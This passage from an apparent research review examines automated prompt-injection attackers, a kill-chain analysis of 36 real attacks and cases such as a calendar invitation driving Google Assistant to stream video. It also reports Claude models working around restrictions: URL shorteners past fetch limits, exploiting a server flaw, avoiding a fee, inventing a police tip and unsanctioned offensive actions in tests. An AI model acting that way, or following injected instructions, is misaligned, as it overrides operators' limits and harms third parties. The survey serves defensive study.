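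These results do not show how much the attacker's reasoning contributed. OpenAI published no success rates for Atlas and no comparison with the same attacker without reasoning. The attacker also had special training, could test its attacks in advance and could read the target's reasoning. OpenAI expects attackers to improve as their underlying models get better at reasoning and planning, which is plausible but untested here.

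OpenAI's later work on GPT-Red roughly isolates the effect of attack training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, then gave both models the same tools and the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Both are reasoning models, so the difference came from GPT-Red's attack training.

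GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack on a simulation and then used it on the live agent by posing as an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### Equal attempts and equal cost

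Searches can differ so much in how much computing they use that comparing them over the same number of attempts is misleading. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave several attackers the same total amount of computing, including any used for training. The attackers targeted Qwen3.6-35B on 949 cases from a newer version of AgentDojo. *Climbing the Hill*'s attacker was trained in advance. Another system, PIMiner, used a library of strategies it had built by attacking this same target. AutoPI needs no training and can either keep rewriting one ready-made attack or work through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection.

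The last column of the table shows how many of 34 broader techniques in the catalogue appeared in each attacker's successful attacks. These counts come from longer runs, in which the two trained attackers had more than an equal share of computing.

| Attacker | Attempts per case | Cases broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
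| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, using the catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

Training in advance helped a great deal, but *Climbing the Hill*'s lead may be smaller than it looks because Damianakis and Psounis could estimate only a minimum for the resources its training used.

AutoPI's attacker broke more than two-thirds of the cases with thinking switched off, helped by a judge that explained in a sentence why each attempt had failed. Each attempt took about 0.6 seconds of computing on one graphics processor. PIMiner's took about 14 seconds, because its attacker wrote around 10,000 tokens each time. Reasoning also adds computing time by making the attacker write more. If it makes each attempt take ten times as long, an attempt with reasoning has to be more useful than ten without. None of these comparisons tests that directly, because the attackers differ in much more than how much they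 write.

The differences between attackers nearly disappeared against Claude Haiku 5.5, a robust target. The ready-made attack succeeded in 4 of 97 cases, and no attacker succeeded in more than 6. These runs had no equal-cost limit, and the margins are far too small to rank the attackers.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

An attacker that breaks the most cases does not necessarily find the most weaknesses. *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many cases as AutoPI's catalogue search but used a third fewer techniques, and over 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority. This comparison favours AutoPI, because Damianakis and Psounis devised the catalogue and built AutoPI to search it. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. AutoPI did not lead overall on a measure that used the similarity of the texts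 instead of the catalogue.

Automated attackers repeat themselves because their training rewards success, and reusing a trick that works is safer than looking for another. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already described how they tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that fail. In early experiments, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender.

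Repetition matters because developers use successful attacks as training data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks, then trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successes. They tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last column gives the success rate of whichever of the three worked best.

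| Attacker | Tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | ASR after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence, and the same happened in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to repetition, since both collections gained little variety after the early part of the attackers' training.

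The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on fewer, but this does not mean that training made it worse than the original model. The test had only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, and the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijackings. The collections of attacks also came from different attackers, so they differed in more than size. Removing near-copies from one collection and training on the rest would test the explanation more directly.

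Another experiment suggests that training on repetitive attacks can make a defence worse. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, and these clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model may have learned to recognise the two templates instead of ignoring planted instructions in general.

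Rewarding an attacker for variety helps only if variety is measured well. PISmith and RL-Hammer both checked for variety by comparing wording. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* and reported that it passed this check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, as Zorz describes. *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* instead keeps a list of the strategies found so far and rewards attacks that the list does not explain well.

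The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers built PIPETTE, which gives the attacker an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo. Attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%), so the safety gain did not come from completing fewer tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the agent learns to do, these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

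More varied training can also make attackers stronger. In *PISmith* (2026), training the attacker on a wider range of tasks raised its single-attempt success rate against a small version of Meta-SecAlign from 87% to 99%.

### Can developers stay ahead?

Developers use these searches to find weaknesses before anyone else does. When the Atlas attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against it and released that version to all Atlas users. The company also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can give it to the automated attacker as a starting point and look for variations.

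The company has several advantages over outsiders. It can read reasoning that Atlas users never see, which may show why an attack failed. It has the model's weights, knows the other defences and can run very large searches. It keeps GPT-Red internal, so attackers can't use it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some complete datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. It resisted 95.9% of direct injections with forged reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, but many of the hardest ones still worked.

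It is unclear how much the privileged access itself helps. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, access to the weights mattered less than having a capable model write the attacks, and outsiders can rent capable models. Outsiders can also build simulations, although GPT-Red had a description of the vending-machine system and a close copy to practise on. For open-weight models, the developer has no advantage in access. Anyone who downloads GPT-OSS-Safeguard can run Claudini's methods on it, and the model's operators may not know that someone has found an attack.

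More seriously, an outsider needs only one technique that the developer has missed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. The model withstood only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, which imitated the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could use that technique too, but had not explored it thoroughly. Google DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker for finding new techniques instead of new wordings.

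Training a model against attacks through one route can make attacks through another more dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5's weakness to pasted instructions appeared in early versions after Anthropic had trained them to recognise injections in tool results. OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, and compares it to scams aimed at people. It says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

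## Records from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulated inboxes, bank accounts and websites. Attacks on real products show what a hijacked agent can reach when people connect it to their email or phone. They provide less evidence about the effect of reasoning, because hardly anyone has repeated one with a less capable model.

### Seven stages of an attack

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36 attacks reported between February 2023 and January 2026. It uses "promptware" to mean prompts that behave like malware. A kill chain is a computer security model that divides a break-in into stages so that defenders can try to interrupt each one. The last column of the table shows how many attacks included each stage, counted from the paper's list of cases.

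| Stage | What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's prompt | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overrides the model's instructions or safety training | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for useful data, tools and permissions | 1 |
| Persistence | The planted text survives to affect later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
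| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, agents or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attack achieves its purpose, such as stealing data | 36 |

None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 had at least four, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack had more than five. Brodt and colleagues conclude that prompt injection has developed from a way to manipulate a chatbot's answer into a way to deliver multi-step attacks.

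This trend does not show that models became better at carrying out attacks, because the products also changed. An attack can't persist in a product that stores nothing, or spread from one that can't use other apps. Some stages also require little capability from the model. In nine of the 17 attacks with persistence, the planted text stayed in an email, document or calendar until the product retrieved it again. The choice of cases may also contribute to the trend, since Brodt and colleagues picked prominent ones and a demonstration of something new attracts more attention.

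Reasoning should help most at the reconnaissance stage, where the model has to work out what to do next. The only attack in Brodt and colleagues' count that included this stage was a 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in which the prompt made an application's model examine what it could access and choose its next actions accordingly. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers often don't need reconnaissance because they write the steps in advance for a particular product. Their count may miss some cases where the model decides steps the attacker left open, since an agent that searches a mailbox for something worth stealing is also making choices. But the record contains far more scripted attacks than improvised ones.

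### From a calendar invitation to a video call

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini models. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led the assistant to open the video-calling app Zoom and stream video of the user. The table breaks this attack into steps, based on the analysis by Brodt and colleagues.

| Step | Who or what supplied it |
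|---|---|
| Put instructions where the assistant would read them | The attacker, by sending the invitation |
| Load the invitation into the prompt | The assistant's calendar function, when the user asked about events |
| Present opening links as the assistant's job | The attacker's text |
| Choose the moment to act | The attacker's text, which named some everyday polite replies as triggers |
| Remember the instruction and notice the trigger | The model |
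| Choose the tool and the link | The attacker's text |
| Call the tool | The model |
| Open Zoom from the assistant | The assistant's permissions on the phone |

Delaying the action until the user sends a polite reply also helps an attack get past a safeguard. Some systems stop an agent from changing its plan while it handles outside content, so attackers plant instructions for the agent to act later, when the user sends an innocent message.

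The model had to accept the instruction and retain it for a while, which took a little goal maintenance. It needed no gap filling, because it did not have to find an app, set up a meeting or decide where to send the video. The assistant's permissions then made a single tool call enough to start surveillance. Extra reasoning would have helped the attack more if the invitation had specified only the goal of viewing the room and not the method.

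Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT, which Brodt and colleagues also analyze, let the attacker add new steps later. A web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In each new conversation, that instruction sent ChatGPT to a page where the attacker could leave new instructions. Such remote control reduces the planning an agent has to do, because the attacker can do it instead. Neither attack required the agent to carry out long harmful tasks like those OpenAI described for its Atlas browser agent.

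### The attacks of July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research on attacking agents that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. In one, the company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was real. A hostile extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

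This attack relied on a software flaw and the assistant's permissions. The request appeared to come from the user, so the extension did not have to persuade the model of anything. Better judgement about suspicious web pages would have done little to help the model. More capable models might read the documents more thoroughly once the task started, but Manifold's finding does not depend on that.

Adversa AI, another security company, lists other targets, including ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to outside services, and agents' stored memories. It traces the attacks to what Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. By this explanation, permissions were again the common cause, though a model still had to follow the untrusted content. The forged click fits this explanation less well, because the extension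 posed as the user instead of planting text for the model to read.

In another demonstration that month, both the model and its permissions failed. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant can remember past conversations and open web pages, so an attacker could try to steal private details by telling it to add them to a web address on the attacker's site and open that address. Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned (Willison, 2026). Ayush Paul found a hole in this design and got Claude to leak its memories. The attack required Claude to follow hostile instructions, but a stricter rule about which addresses it could open could have prevented the leak even when it followed them.

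System design also determined the outcome of an academic attack on web agents, reported by Forkast. Researchers from Seoul National University, the company Largosoft and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign exploited the fact that some agents number page elements in order, which makes the numbers predictable. ChatGPT Atlas was immune because it uses random identifiers. The immunity came from the software around the model, so it is not evidence that the model in Atlas reasoned better than the others.

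### Contests and thefts

The July attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, as were nearly all of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected. Demonstrations can prove that a product is vulnerable, but they don't show how often criminals exploit the vulnerability or whether the attack would be worth their time.

The first financial loss in the collection came in November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The agent was the target of a public contest to do this, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt. The winner confused the agent about its tools, and a single transfer then emptied the wallet. The loss depended more on the agent's ability to move money than on any long plan it made, and the failed attempts matter as much here as they do in a benchmark.

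Brodt and colleagues also use a theft from AIXBT, an AI agent that dealt in cryptocurrency, as an example of the financial harm that promptware can cause. The agent lost more than 55 ether, worth about $100,000, in March 2025. But the headline of one news report they cite says the hacker had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. If so, the thief could give it orders through its operator's controls. That access explains the theft better than an indirect injection or the agent's reasoning does.

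### Persistence with no attacker present

Some of the best evidence about how agents deal with obstacles comes from cases where nobody attacked them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes what Claude models did on real websites. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude exploited a software flaw on a university server in one case, and in another searched a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Claude also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool.

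That last workaround matters for security because limits on such a tool can protect private data, as they were meant to in Paul's demonstration. A hijacked agent that looked for ways around those limits could remove a safeguard the attacker didn't know about. Anthropic's report does not show a hijacked agent doing this, since Claude was pursuing an ordinary task in the cases it describes.

In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police form while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as it had been assigned to do. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone who matched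 a description, although the page contained no description. This is closer to gap filling than to a clear workaround, because the model had a vague assignment and an empty form and invented what was missing. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. It did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred, so the report can't show how likely Claude is to work around a restriction. Rijo also notes that the review was unfinished.

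*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%). In these tests, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access switched on. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate search of about 481 million transcripts, which found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The number is low partly because Claude often had no opportunity to do so, since a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of the transcripts for closer review.

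In those four incidents, Claude had been falsely told in an outside partner's test that it was in a simulation without internet access. This could explain why it attacked real systems, so Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged in writing that there was a greater chance of real harm, but still took offensive actions. Similarly, the coding agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment still edited programs after finding that the bug was gone.

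### How far this applies to hijacked agents

To hijack an agent, an attacker must divert it to a new goal, and the agent must then achieve that goal. These incidents provide evidence only about the second step, because the agent's goal came from whoever had set the task. The incidents make it less safe to assume that a login page, a fee or a blocked tool will stop an agent that has already adopted an attacker's goal.

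However, an agent may be less persistent with an injected goal than with an assigned one. In WASP, GPT-4o sometimes returned to the user's task after starting on the attacker's. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models never left their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. The same persistence with an assigned task could make an agent harder to hijack.

The cybersecurity incidents are also unusual because the tests instructed the models to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. An attacker could request one through an injection, but the model would first have to accept the request, and the safeguards could still block it. A direct test would put the same obstacle, such as a fee, in front of a user's goal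 and an injected goal, and count how often the agent worked around it for each goal.

### The missing comparisons

Measuring uplift from real incidents would require knowing how well the same attack works against a weaker model or with thinking off. Published cases seldom include this comparison. Companies and researchers choose which incidents to report and rarely include failed attacks, so the success rate usually can't be calculated. A company may also fix a product before anyone can repeat the attack.

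The full logs would help separate the agent's contribution from the attacker's, because a stolen file looks the same whether the attacker named it or the agent found it. These logs are rarely public, but Anthropic published one of its incident transcripts so that others could study it. Researchers could continue that transcript from the same point with several models, with thinking on and off, as Jia and colleagues did with AgentDojo. One transcript would not give a general rate, but it could show whether reasoning made a given model more likely to continue or to stop.
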